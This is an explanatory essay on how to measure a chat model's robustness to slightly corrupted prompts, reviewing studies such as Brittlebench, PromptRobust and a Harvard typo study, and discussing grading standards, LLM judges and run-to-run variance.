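# Reasonable robustness: how a chat model should respond to a slightly corrupted prompt

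## What counts as a slightly corrupted prompt, and what the reply is compared with

Chat models are language models that reply to messages people type, called prompts. Robustness is how well a model still replies when the prompt contains a misspelling, an odd word, or two words in the wrong order. To measure it, a tester has to decide which changes to a prompt count as small, and then make the harder decision of what the reply to the changed prompt should match.

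In the prompt "What is the capital of Austraia?", the last word could be "Australia" with the L missing or "Austria" with an extra A. The capital is Canberra in the first case and Vienna in the second. A tester who made the prompt by dropping a letter from "Australia" will mark Vienna wrong. But another tester could have made the same prompt by adding a letter to "Austria", and the model can't tell from the prompt which word the tester started with.

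Most typos cause far less trouble. *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* (2025), which tests systems that look up documents before they answer, includes the query "when does the cannes film festival take plac". Only "place" plausibly fits at the end, and most readers would supply the missing "e" without noticing.

The clean prompt is the prompt before the change, the corrupted prompt is the prompt after it, and the clean reply is the model's answer to the clean prompt. The intended question is what the writer wanted to ask. A change is meaning-preserving if a reader can still recover the intended question and its correct answer stays the same. "Take plac" easily meets this definition, but "Austraia" arguably doesn't. A tester running an experiment has both prompts, but an ordinary chat contains only the corrupted one, and the clean prompt exists,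 if anywhere, in the user's head.

### Kinds of small change

Misspellings are the best-studied kind of corruption. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) uses four types from older research on typing. In a replacement, the typist hits the wrong key, usually one next to the right key. In an insertion they hit an extra key, and in a deletion they miss one. In a transposition they type two adjacent letters in the wrong order, often because the two hands mistime their keystrokes. The Damerau–Levenshtein distance between two strings is the smallest number of these edits that turns one into the other. For example, "Austraia" is at distance one from both "Australia" and "Austria".

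Other misspellings come from not knowing how to spell the word. *How Important is `Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) models these separately from typing errors. It draws on research that found that second-language writers make more spelling errors than native writers, with a similar distribution across error categories.

Spacing errors merge two words ("capitalof") or split one ("capi tal"). *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a robustness test from Meta, groups them with typos as word-level changes.

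A synonym change replaces a word with another of nearly the same meaning, which can still change the answer. Replacing "capital" with "main city" in "What is the capital of Australia?", for example, invites the answer Sydney instead of Canberra. A word swap exchanges the positions of two words. It can be harmless, as in "What the is capital of Australia?", but swapping the currencies in "How many euros are 10 pounds?" produces a grammatical question with a different answer. A misspelling is usually recognizable as an error, but a bad synonym or an unlucky swap may not be. A mistyped number may also go unnoticed, so Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026) excluded digits from their simulated typing errors in *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*

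Hu and colleagues are sceptical of synonym and word-order tests in general, calling such edits "largely theoretical" and chosen to probe a model rather than to reproduce anything a user does. That seems fair for randomly shuffled words, but less so for odd word choices, which do appear in the English of people who learned it late. In *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) approximate such English with prompts that have changed vocabulary, altered word order and missing articles, but they warn that neither these prompts nor their simulated typos represent what people naturally write.

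Hu and colleagues tested how many errors a prompt can contain before models become less accurate. Accuracy stayed flat until about 12% of the words contained an error, then fell. With an error in every word, the models lost 30 to 40 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Making three edits to each of 20% of the words reduced accuracy about twice as much as making one edit to each of 50%, because a word with three errors is often unrecoverable, while a word with one is still readable in context. The study used small open-weight models, so the 12% figure doesn't show where a current frontier model would start to fail.

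Part of the explanation is that language models process text as tokens, chunks that are often whole common words, and a misspelling can break a familiar token into several unfamiliar ones. Hu and colleagues found that the share of the clean prompt's tokens that survived each kind of change correlated strongly with the change in accuracy (0.79). Adding new tokens beside the old ones lowered accuracy only slightly. So a change that looks trivial to a human reader can be large when measured in tokens, and the number of wrong letters is only a rough guide to its size.

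### Accidents, attacks and how common errors are

A typo in a prompt can be an accident or part of an attack. *Robustness in Large Language Models*, a survey by Kumar and Mishra (2025), separates noisy user input from input that somebody has manipulated to cause a specific failure, but notes that attackers use typos too. An attacker can try hundreds of variants and keep the one that makes the model fail, while a person typing on a phone doesn't choose typos for their effect. Tests with attacks therefore measure the worst case, and tests with accidental errors measure something closer to the typical one. Reasonable robustness concerns accidental errors because it is a question about everyday use. *Resilience of Large Language Models for Noisy Instructions*, by Wang, Wei and colleagues (2024), also covers only errors that occur naturally and without malicious intent.

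Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4 check 500 real user inputs from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. It found typos, grammatical mistakes or material unrelated to the main request in more than 40% of them. That figure combines all three problems, so the share of inputs with typos is unknown. The conversations date from the early days of ChatGPT.

More recent work compares groups of messages but gives no clean error rate. Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, ran a rule-based grammar checker over about 1,000 real conversations and over imitations of them in which a language model played the user. The real users had a higher error rate than five of the seven simulated ones, so a tester who asks a model to write "realistic" test prompts will often get prompts with too few errors. People may also write less carefully to a machine. In *Mind the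 Gap* (2025), messages to human agents scored 5.3% higher on grammatical fluency than messages to AI assistants.

One figure does isolate typos, but it comes from a different population, prompts that programmers had written into their software. *PromptSet* (2024) estimates that about one in eight of these prompts contains a typo. The estimate rests on a spell-checker whose hits were mostly false alarms. Two authors checked 200 of the hits by hand and found that 33% to 40% were real errors.

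### Four standards for the reply

Kumar and Mishra complain that robustness has no standard definition, and their own formal description illustrates the problem. It defines robustness as the degree to which a model's output "remains stable or correct" when the input changes. Stability and correctness are different requirements, and the description leaves open which one a model has to meet.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models*, keep the two apart. In simplified notation, their definition asks a model to keep this sum small, even under the most damaging change in whatever set the tester allows:

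L(M(x), y) + α · L(M(x′), y′) + β · d(M(x), M(x′))

The clean prompt is x and the corrupted one is x′, y and y′ are their correct answers, and M(x) is the model's reply to x. The first two terms use L, a penalty for a wrong reply, and the third penalizes d, a distance between the two replies. If a model gets the clean prompt wrong and the corrupted prompt right, its second term is lower and its third term is higher than those of a model that gets both wrong in the same way. Whether it scores better or worse overall depends on the weights α and β, which Zhang and colleagues leave adjustable.

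The formula does not separately account for how well a reply explains something, or for what the user wanted when the typed words suggest something else. Adding these two makes four candidate standards.

| Standard | What the reply to the corrupted prompt must do | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Give the reference answer, the one a benchmark counts as correct | An answer key |
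| Same meaning | Mean the same as the clean reply | The clean reply |
| Equal quality | Be as good as the clean reply, whatever it says | The clean reply and a way to score both |
| Intended question | Serve what the person wanted to ask | Knowledge of what that was |

The rows give the same result on easy cases. For example, a model passes on every row if it answers "Canberra" to both "Wat is the capital of Australia?" and the clean version.

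Suppose instead that the model answers "Sydney" to the clean prompt and "Canberra" to the misspelled one. The second answer is correct, but a test of sameness counts the change in meaning as a failure, though it would have passed the model for answering "Sydney" both times. In the experiments of Hu and colleagues, every kind of typing error led the model to correct some answers it had got wrong on the clean prompt, and to get others wrong that had been right.

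A request such as "Sugest a name for my bakery" has no reference answer, so the correct-answer standard cannot be applied. The replies to the clean and corrupted prompts may suggest different names, and so differ in meaning, but be equally good. It would be odd to count this difference as a fault, since people asking for a bakery name don't expect the same one every time.

A reply can also stay correct but get worse when the prompt is corrupted. Suppose a student asks for help with an equation. The reply to the clean prompt works through the steps, while the reply to the misspelled version gives the right number with no working. Both match the answer key, but a human reader would prefer the first. A reward model, which is trained on human preferences to give a prompt and reply a single quality score, would probably score the first higher too.

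A reply to a prompt containing "Austraia" can match the answer key and the clean reply without answering the question the user intended. If the tester started from "Australia" and the model replies "Canberra", the reply matches both, but it is the wrong capital for a user who was trying to type "Austria". A reply that gives both capitals, or asks which country the person meant, would help either user, but it no longer means the same as the clean reply, and a strict grader might mark it wrong. Which reply is best depends on how probable each country is and how serious a wrong guess would be.

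The term "semantic equivalence", which means that two texts have the same meaning, can be confusing because testers apply it to both prompts and replies. Prompts that ask the same thing can still get replies that disagree. A model can also give the same reply to prompts that ask different things, which is a fault if the right answers differ.

### Replies that vary by themselves, and the models that grade them

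A clean prompt seldom has just one reply to compare with. A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. This is called sampling, and it is why the same prompt can produce different wording each time. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token.

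Even at temperature zero, a model can give different replies to the same prompt. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, one model received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different replies. When Hu and colleagues ran the same clean prompts twice without sampling, 7.5% of the answers switched between right and wrong. They attribute this to how the computation batches prompts and to small differences in the order of its arithmetic.

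The resampling baseline is how much replies differ when the same clean prompt is run again. Without it, a tester who finds a difference between one reply to the clean prompt and one reply to the corrupted prompt has learned little, since the difference might have appeared without any typo. The problem is worst for open-ended requests, where two good replies may share hardly a sentence. In their study of simulated typos, Liu and colleagues switched sampling off for questions with fixed answers but used temperatures of up to 0.7 for open-ended ones.

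Someone has to read two such replies to decide whether they agree or which is better, and experiments produce far more text than people can read. Testers therefore often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades or compares replies under written instructions. It can also compare prompts. A judge that is reliable on one of these questions may be poor at another, so testers need to check it against human judgments on the question they will use it for.

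Romanou and colleagues asked a judge model whether corrupted prompts had lost information needed for the answer, and its verdicts matched those of human experts 94% of the time. But it found a loss in only five of 2,400 cases. A judge that always answered "nothing lost" would probably have matched the experts about as often, so the 94% is little evidence that this one can detect when a typo has ruined a prompt. Romanou and colleagues also mention in a footnote that judges tend to favor text they generated themselves, which is a problem when the task is to choose between replies.

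## The Harvard typo study: does a corrupted prompt still ask the same question?

In the Harvard study of simulated typos, Liu and colleagues checked a sample of their own corrupted prompts by hand, and on average more than a third of the most heavily misspelled ones failed. By contrast, the LLM judge that Romanou and colleagues used found almost no damage in their prompts. The two studies changed their prompts in different ways, so the results don't contradict each other. But the Harvard figure raises a problem for any test of robustness, because missing the original answer isn't necessarily a mistake if the prompt no longer asks the original question.

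### Four versions of every prompt

Liu and colleagues took their prompts from six benchmarks. Three have an answer key. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, GSM8K of maths problems, and HellaSwag of short passages that need the most plausible continuation. The other three are open-ended. In MT-Bench, an LLM judge scores each reply in a two-turn conversation from 0 to 5. IFEval contains instructions that a program can check, and a reply passes only if it follows all of them. In AlpacaFarm, an LLM judge compares the model's reply with a fixed reference reply, and the model gets one point for a win and half a point for a tie. None of the six compares a reply with the same model's reply to the clean prompt, so the study doesn't measure whether replies kept the same meaning.

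Each prompt came in four versions: clean, with typos, rewritten in second-language-style English, and rewritten with typos added. Liu and colleagues did the rewriting with Trans-EnV, a rule-based tool, using eight of its first-language settings, including Arabic and French. They left any answer options clean. They tested GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and two much smaller models, Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-3-8B.

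The typos came from MulTypo, the generator that *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* introduced. The number of typos is the number of words multiplied by a rate the tester chooses. Liu and colleagues used rates of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, which after rounding give one, two and four typos in the six-word question "What is the capital of Australia?"

For each typo, MulTypo picks a random word, weighted by the square root of its length because people mistype longer words more often. "Australia" gets about a quarter of the total weight in this question. The program then picks a letter, never the first and more often one near the end, and one of four kinds of typing error. Replacements and transpositions follow the keyboard layout. At the lowest rate, a deletion should turn "Australia" into "Austraia" about once in every hundred runs.

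MulTypo leaves digits and number words alone so that a typo can't change the figures in a maths problem. It doesn't protect names or small words such as "not".

MulTypo's developers showed people 15 English sentences with errors it had generated. The average participant found 10 of them natural, against about 5 of 15 for a generator that ignored the keyboard layout. Sentences with higher typo rates looked less natural. Liu and colleagues describe the 0.7 rate as a severe stress test rather than everyday typing, which seems right. Even the lowest rate is close to the point where accuracy began to fall in Hu and colleagues' experiments.

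### The human check

To check whether the typos changed the prompts' meaning, Liu and colleagues randomly sampled 45 clean prompts, ten from each benchmark with an answer key and five from each open-ended one. They took one misspelled version of each prompt at each error rate, which gave 135 to check. Two members of the research team compared each misspelled version with its clean prompt and judged, yes or no, whether it kept the overall meaning and intent of the task, and whether it kept the key information needed to complete it. They also rated readability from 1 (difficult to understand) to 3 (easy to understand). A third member settled disagreements.

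A prompt counted as preserved only if the answer to both questions was yes. The answers can differ. If typos garble the name in "Write a short biography of Ada Lovelace", the prompt still asks for a biography, but nobody can tell whose. The rule doesn't consider readability, so a prompt that takes some effort to read can still count as preserved.

The preservation rate was 88.3% at the lowest typo rate, 76.7% at the middle one and 63.3% at the highest. For second-language-style rewriting without typos, it was between 60.0% and 73.3%, depending on the first language, which is about the same as at the highest typo rate.

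A separate check of prompts with both typos and rewriting gave higher preservation rates of 91.7%, 79.2% and 70.8%. Adding typos can't restore meaning that the rewriting removed, so the difference presumably comes from the choice of prompts. Liu and colleagues made this second set from only 12 clean prompts, and they warn against comparing it with the first. The gap suggests that choosing different prompts can change the preservation rate by around 20 points in samples this small.

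It's also unclear what the raters were measuring. They could see the clean prompt, which made garbled words easier to recognize than they would be from the corrupted version alone. But seeing the original might also have led raters to penalize the loss of a detail that didn't affect the answer. A more direct test would show people only the corrupted prompt, ask them to write down what they think it means, and compare their responses with the clean prompt.

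### How much the scores fell

The table gives scores on clean prompts and on prompts with typos at the highest rate, for four of the benchmarks.

| Model | GSM8K (% correct) | IFEval (% passed) | MT-Bench (0–5) | AlpacaFarm (% of points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 96.8 → 91.0 | 78.4 → 52.9 | 4.40 → 4.18 | 92.2 → 91.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 95.5 → 88.9 | 74.7 → 55.5 | 4.11 → 3.87 | 79.2 → 71.1 |
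| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.2 → 68.1 | 56.7 → 43.4 | 3.66 → 3.14 | 44.7 → 39.4 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 76.9 → 58.1 | 56.0 → 37.7 | 3.54 → 3.07 | 67.9 → 56.4 |

GPT-5.2's score fell more than any other model's on IFEval and less than any other's on AlpacaFarm, although the typos came from the same generator at the same rate. Liu and colleagues suggest that typos can damage the keywords that IFEval's program checks for. If a prompt asks for a letter containing the word "sincerely" and a typo turns that into "sincrely", a model that copies the typo fails the check even though it followed the prompt as written. AlpacaFarm compares each reply with a reference reply. GPT-5.2 already won most of these comparisons on clean prompts, so many of its replies could get somewhat worse and still win.

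At the lowest typo rate, GSM8K scores fell by only 1.3 to 2.7 points. Some of that drop could be the ordinary variation that a resampling baseline measures.

Prompts that had lost their original question probably don't explain all of the loss at the highest typo rate. They could in principle, because the human check found that 36.7% of prompts at that rate were not preserved, which is more than any percentage loss in the table. But the models probably answered some of those prompts correctly and some of the preserved ones incorrectly. GPT-5.2 still solved 91% of the maths problems. Either typos ruin fewer maths problems than other prompts, which is plausible because MulTypo doesn't alter numbers, or the model recovered some questions that the raters considered lost.

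The published scores don't distinguish between these possibilities, and Liu and colleagues say the drops reflect the whole procedure, including any damage to the task. They suggest that future work repeat the analysis on preserved prompts only. A drop on those prompts would be much better evidence that the models lack robustness.

### When two kinds of error meet

Real prompts often contain several kinds of error, so Liu and colleagues also tested whether the losses add up. Their interaction measure is:

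δ = (loss from rewriting + loss from typos) − loss from both together

A positive δ means that the two changes together did less harm than their separate losses added together, and a negative δ means they did more. For example, on GSM8K with the Arabic setting and the highest typo rate, GPT-5.2 got 96.8% of the clean problems right, 71.7% of the rewritten ones, 91.0% of those with typos and 64.6% of those with both. The separate losses of 25.1 and 5.8 points add up to 30.9, while the combined loss is 32.2, so δ is −1.3 points.

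δ followed no general pattern. Its average was close to zero on GSM8K, slightly negative on AlpacaFarm and positive on MMLU, where LLaMA-3-8B had a δ of about 11 points. Some positive values are unsurprising, because if the rewriting has already made a model get a question wrong, a typo can't lower its score on that question any further.

The 25-point loss from rewriting alone is more striking than the interaction. GPT-5.2 lost only 5.8 points when there were seven typos for every ten words, so missing articles and unusual word order probably didn't cause a 25-point loss. It seems more likely that the rewriting removed or altered something the problems depended on, which would fit the low preservation rates.

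### Whether the judge agreed with people

An LLM judge assigns the MT-Bench and AlpacaFarm scores, so their reliability depends on the judge. To check the judge on MT-Bench, Liu and colleagues scored 96 replies themselves, 24 for each version of the prompts. The rank correlation between the judge's scores and theirs was 0.44, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The average gap between the two scores was 0.90 points, which is larger than any of the losses from typos shown in the table (0.22 to 0.52 points).

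Random errors would largely cancel out over many replies, but errors that favor one version of the prompts would not. In this sample, the judge scored replies to clean prompts 0.37 points higher than people did, and replies to prompts with typos 0.32 points lower. If that bias is real, it would make typos look more harmful than they are. But the difference may be due to chance, since each figure is based on 24 replies and the replies for different versions did not come from matched prompts.

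On AlpacaFarm, the judge and the human raters agreed on 69 of 96 comparisons. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.53, usually considered moderate. The GSM8K and IFEval results don't depend on a judge, so they are firmer evidence, at least about how the models handled the prompts they received.

### When a synonym changes the question

The rewriting tool changes vocabulary as well as grammar, and automatic changes to vocabulary can make a model less accurate. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) had a language model grade students' science answers before and after altering the wording. They altered the text to be graded rather than a user's question, but the comparison between kinds of change is still useful. Synonyms reduced grading accuracy more than typos or any other change to the wording that they tried, while paraphrasing made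 almost no difference.

Their examples suggest why. One student, asked what happens in a circuit when a switch closes, wrote "The motor will go on." The synonym software changed this to "The alarm will go off." The model correctly marked the new answer wrong, but the test counted this as an error. Another student had explained why topaz is the hardest of several minerals, and the software reduced the explanation to phrases like "none others them same materials". The model rejected this too, on the grounds that the student had named quartz, a word that didn't appear in the altered answer. Here the model did make a mistake, but an accuracy score treats the two cases alike.

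Morris, Lifland and colleagues had demonstrated the problem years earlier in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020). They studied TextFooler and GeneticAttack, two attacks on models that classify reviews as positive or negative. Both attacks replace words with supposed synonyms until the classification changes. In one film review, TextFooler replaced "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" with "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier switched from positive to negative, as many human readers would.

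Morris and colleagues asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They set the threshold at 4, but TextFooler's changes averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70. A grammar checker also found that 38% of the changes introduced errors. They then made TextFooler's limits much stricter, allowing only replacements that automatic measures rated as very close in meaning and that passed the grammar checker. People's ratings rose to about 4, and the attack's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. This suggests that much of the classifiers' apparent weakness came from changes that altered the meaning. But stricter limits also leave an attack with fewer words to try, so its success rate would probably have fallen somewhat even if the excluded replacements had preserved the meaning.

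Bad synonyms often arise because a word has several senses and the software ignores which one the sentence uses. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) gives the example of a film review that says "I highly recommend it". WordNet, a lexical database that some of these attacks use, lists "commend" as a synonym for one sense of "recommend" and "urge" for another, but only "commend" fits the review. Chiang and Lee analyzed 26,600 replacements by an attack that relies on WordNet. Only 20.2% matched the original word's intended sense, while 75.4% belonged to a different sense. These shares are approximate because software identified the senses.

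A language model that reads the whole sentence should choose better synonyms. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) told one to replace words in benchmark questions but keep the meaning and any technical terms. The 23 models they tested still lost an average of 7.72 percentage points on MMLU. When the researchers kept the words but changed the grammatical structure, the loss was only 1.64 points. They conclude that models depend more on surface word patterns than on an abstract grasp of language.

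Another possible explanation is that the rewriting made some questions harder. In one of their own examples, a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, the correct option changes from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities". A careful reader could still work out the answer, but it's harder without the name of the theory. Larger models lost more on MMLU than smaller ones, which fits this explanation, since losing a technical term affects only a model that had learned it. Kostić and colleagues report no human check of whether the rewritten questions kept their meaning, so it's hard to say how common such cases are.

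### Japanese typing errors

A question can still be understandable when one of its words is wrong. People often type Japanese by spelling words by sound in Roman letters, which software converts into Japanese characters. Many words sound alike, so the software may insert a correctly written word that has the right sound but the wrong meaning. If the typist hits a wrong key, the software converts the wrong sound and often produces a meaningless string.

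Mibayashi and Ohshima (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors*, tested 11 fairly small models on 384 multiple-choice questions with simulated errors of both kinds. Replacing words with homophones lowered average accuracy only slightly, from 60.9% to 60.5%. Swapped keystrokes lowered it to 56.2%, and wrong keystrokes to 54.2%.

One question asked which Nintendo console, as of 2024, has a controller with eight buttons. The conversion error replaced "currently" with "original sin", which is also pronounced *genzai*, and the question still got a correct answer. In another question, "logistic regression" became the nonsensical "logistic session period", but anyone who knows some statistics can guess the intended term. A typing error can make the meaning harder to recover. When *kansi*, part of a phrase meaning "about", became *knasi*, the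 software produced a meaningless string, and the reader had to rely on the rest of the question.

The design may account for part of the difference. Only words on a prepared list could change into homophones, so these errors may have affected less of the text. The answer options stayed clean, which helps a model guess what a damaged question was about. The Nintendo question hardly needed the word "currently", because it still contained the year. A correct answer therefore doesn't prove that the model worked out the intended word, but it does show that a question can remain answerable even when one of its words changes to something absurd.

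### What "slightly" can mean

The number of changed letters is an unreliable measure of how slight a corruption is. One missing letter can make a question ambiguous, as in "Austraia", which could mean Australia or Austria, yet people can often read a text in which the inner letters of every word are scrambled.

Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, investigated why scrambled text stays readable. If only the first and last letters of each word keep their places, "form" and "from" become indistinguishable. But in a large collection of British English, only about 0.12% of distinct words could be confused with another word in this way. For those words, BERT, an older language model, used the rest of the sentence to pick the right one about 97% of the time. The rest of the sentence was not scrambled, so this shows how much context can help, not how well a model reads text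 in which every word is damaged.

Counting damaged words doesn't work much better. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) damaged prompts in several ways at comparable rates. Deleting words, or replacing them with function words such as "the", reduced accuracy more than scrambling their letters did, probably because a scrambled word still contains evidence of what it was, while a deleted or replaced word has to be inferred from context alone.

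It makes more sense to set the limit by whether a reader can recover the question. Morris and colleagues apply this idea to misspellings, which they say preserve meaning as long as human readers can correct them. We can extend it to synonyms, word swaps and conversion errors by calling a corruption slight if a competent reader who sees only the corrupted prompt, and any conversation before it, can tell with confidence what the writer wanted to ask. By this rule, "logistic session period" is a slight corruption for a reader who knows statistics. "Austraia" isn't, because it could mean Australia or Austria, unless the conversation has already mentioned something like Sydney or Vienna. A typo that turns "now" into "not" isn't slight either if it reverses the meaning of the sentence and gives the reader no reason to suspect an error.

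This limit is less precise than a count of letters. Readers differ in what they know, and confidence is a matter of degree, so a tester would have to choose a cut-off, such as nine readers out of ten.

The correct answer also has to stay the same, and it can change even when the meaning is recoverable. Morris and colleagues mention the task of deciding whether a passage is in Modern or Early Modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but can change the right answer. Similarly, if a user asks "Is 'recieve' spelled correctly?", a model that silently corrected the misspelling would give the wrong answer.

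A model's internal state contains some information about whether it is likely to fail. Garg and Beck trained a simple classifier to predict failure from a model's activity after its first layer, before the model had written anything. When they compared a damaged prompt that the model would get wrong with one that it would get right, the classifier assigned the higher risk to the first about 78% of the time, on average. It worked best when the damage resembled the damage in its training data. Garg and Beck suggest that a system could respond to a high predicted risk by checking its answer or asking the user for clarification.

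## Brittlebench: the correct answer must survive the typo

When the errors in a prompt don't change the question, the simplest requirement is that the model still answer it correctly. Testing this takes only a benchmark with an answer key and a program that adds errors to the questions. Half of the benchmarks in the Harvard study work this way, as did an early test whose figures still circulate.

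### PromptRobust and its search for harmful typos

*PromptRobust* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested six models, including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Llama 2, on tasks ranging from classifying film reviews to translation and maths. It corrupted the instruction in each input, such as "Classify this review as positive or negative", but left the item it applied to, such as the review itself, unchanged.

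The corruptions came from attack programs, which try out changes to an instruction and keep the ones that make the model fail on as many items as possible. Two of these programs, TextBugger and DeepWordBug, add typos. Two others, BertAttack and the TextFooler program that Morris and colleagues studied, replace words with supposed synonyms. To compare tasks with different scoring systems, Zhu and colleagues used a relative measure, the performance drop rate:

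PDR = 1 − (score with the corrupted instruction ÷ score with the clean instruction)

A model that falls from 80% to 60% has a rate of 0.25, and one that falls from 40% to 20% has a rate of 0.5, though both lose 20 points. A negative rate means the score rose.

Across models and datasets, the two typo programs averaged rates of 0.21 and 0.17, and the two synonym programs averaged 0.31 and 0.33. Zhu and colleagues concluded that language models aren't robust to such changes. Three years later, *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cited drops of roughly 20% to 33% to argue that models will do worse for people without a lawyer than legal benchmarks suggest.

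But these figures come from deliberate attacks, and the harm was mostly specific to the model under attack. When Zhu and colleagues took the typos that had most damaged one model and gave them to another, the second model's score fell by no more than 4% on average. (This excludes transfers to Vicuna, an early open model whose results swung wildly in both directions.) An accidental typo is more like these transferred typos, since nobody chose it to defeat the model that receives it. The study's design also magnifies the effect of a bad instruction, because the same instruction accompanies every item in the dataset, while a user's typo affects one message.

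The synonym figures have the problem described in the previous section. TextFooler changed "calculate the answer to the following problem" to "calculate the address". Five volunteers judged at least 85% of the corrupted instructions acceptable, but they seem to have been lenient. One instruction that passed was to resolve a mathematical answer, when the original was to resolve a mathematical question.

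### What Brittlebench accepts as the same question

Brittlebench, a benchmark by Romanou and colleagues (revised October 2026), applies each kind of change at a fixed setting to questions from existing benchmarks, rather than searching for the worst change. The main results cover six multiple-choice sets: MMLU, ARC (school science), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MathQA, LogiQA (logic puzzles) and GPQA (graduate-level science). The models are Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and six open-weight models from the Llama and Qwen families.

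At the word level, Brittlebench adds typos, inserts spaces, merges or splits words, and deletes small words such as "of". It also pads prompts with quotation marks or blank lines, adds personas and emotional appeals, and paraphrases questions.

A change counts as meaning-preserving if the reference answer stays the same and the prompt keeps the information needed to reach it. This rule is looser than requiring the same meaning. For example, replacing "capital" with "seat of government" passes in a question about Australia, because the answer is still Canberra. The same replacement fails in a question about the Netherlands, where the capital is Amsterdam but the government sits in The Hague.

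Romanou and colleagues defend the rule on practical grounds, since a user who makes a typo expects the same output as before.

To check that its changes met the rule, Brittlebench had three experts label 35 samples for each combination of benchmark and high-risk change, and an LLM judge label 100. The high-risk changes were typos, deleted words, merged words and split words. The reported preservation rate of 99.8% is based on the judge's labels, which marked five prompts as damaged. The experts probably found more. They disagreed with the judge in 6% of cases, and since the judge called almost every prompt intact, most of those must be prompts that the experts considered damaged. The five prompts the judge marked as damaged involved words like "greater than", which a stray space can break up, and small words that specify how two quantities are related.

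The different rules may explain part of the gap between this rate and the much lower ones in the Harvard study. A reader who can't reconstruct a whole multiple-choice question can often still pick the right option, and Brittlebench's rule covers only the answer.

The typo program corrupts prompts heavily. By default, it gives each word a 50% chance of a typo, so a ten-word question would have about five damaged words. That is about four times the rate at which accuracy began to fall in Hu and colleagues' experiments, so Brittlebench's main typo results apply to very careless typing.

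### Separating hard questions from fragile ones

A model can fail a question because it is too hard in any wording, or because the model can answer it in one wording but not in another. An accuracy score combines both kinds of failure. Romanou and colleagues separate them by splitting the variance of the model's scores.

Give each reply a 1 if it is correct and a 0 if it isn't. For question *i*, let pᵢ be the share of versions the model gets right, and let p̄ be the average of these shares over all questions. A set of ones and zeros in which the share of ones is p has a variance of p(1 − p), so:

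- total variance = p̄(1 − p̄)
- prompt part = the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)
- item part = the average of (pᵢ − p̄)²

The prompt part measures how much the scores vary between versions of the same question, and the item part measures how much the questions differ from one another. Multiplying out the brackets turns the prompt part into p̄ minus the average of pᵢ², and the item part into the average of pᵢ² minus p̄². Adding them cancels the average of pᵢ² and leaves p̄ − p̄², which is the total variance.

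The brittleness score is the prompt part divided by the total. The table works it out for four questions in four versions each.

| Question | Scores on the four versions | Share right | Contribution to prompt part | Contribution to item part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1111 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.191 |
| B | 0000 | 0 | 0 | 0.316 |
| C | 1100 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.004 |
| D | 1110 | 0.75 | 0.188 | 0.035 |
| Average | | 0.5625 | 0.109 | 0.137 |

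The total variance is 0.246, and the brittleness score is 0.109 ÷ 0.246, or 0.44. Questions A and B add nothing to the prompt part because the model consistently gets one right and the other wrong.

The score is a share, so it doesn't measure how often typos cause errors. A model could answer 100 questions in four versions each, getting 99 right every time and the last one right in two versions. It would have made two mistakes in 400 replies, but its brittleness score would be 0.50, higher than in the table, where the model made seven mistakes in 16. The score is also the same whether a model fails on the clean prompt and succeeds on the corrupted one or does the reverse.

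Prompt changes accounted for roughly half of the total variance for most of the open-weight models, and more than a quarter for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. These figures cover every kind of change in Brittlebench, including padding and personas, so typos account for only part of that share.

On MMLU and GPQA, the prompt part made up more than half of the variance. Romanou and colleagues suggest that many models have reached a similar level on these benchmarks, so they differ mainly in their sensitivity to wording. That is plausible for MMLU, but GPQA is much harder, and some of the smaller models may have been guessing. A model that picks one of four options at random is right about a quarter of the time on every question, so nearly all its variance falls in the prompt part, even though the wording doesn't affect its answers.

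*Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) reports a strong positive correlation between a model's accuracy on a benchmark and its robustness on that benchmark, and argues that questions that are easy for a model stay easy in any wording. A model can still have a high brittleness score on an easy benchmark. As it approaches full marks, both parts of the variance shrink, but the prompt part can shrink more slowly and so become a larger share of the total.

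### One run per prompt

Romanou and colleagues ran each version of each question once. If a model is right about question C on half of its attempts, whatever the spelling, it could easily produce the pattern 1100 by chance. They acknowledge this and describe the prompt part as an upper limit on the variance that the changes caused. Their full derivation has a third term for differences between runs, but they assume this term is close to zero because they ran the models with little or no randomness.

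Much of the variance that the brittleness score attributes to prompts may come from differences between runs. When Hu and colleagues ran clean prompts repeatedly, 7.5% of the answers switched between right and wrong, which implies a variance between runs of half that, or 0.0375. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 78.6% on Brittlebench's clean questions, which gives a total variance of about 0.168. If its answers were as unstable as those in Hu and colleagues' experiment, differences between runs would make up 22% of its variance, not far below the share that the score attributes to prompts. Hu and colleagues used small models, so Claude's figure could be much lower, but measuring it would take more than one run.

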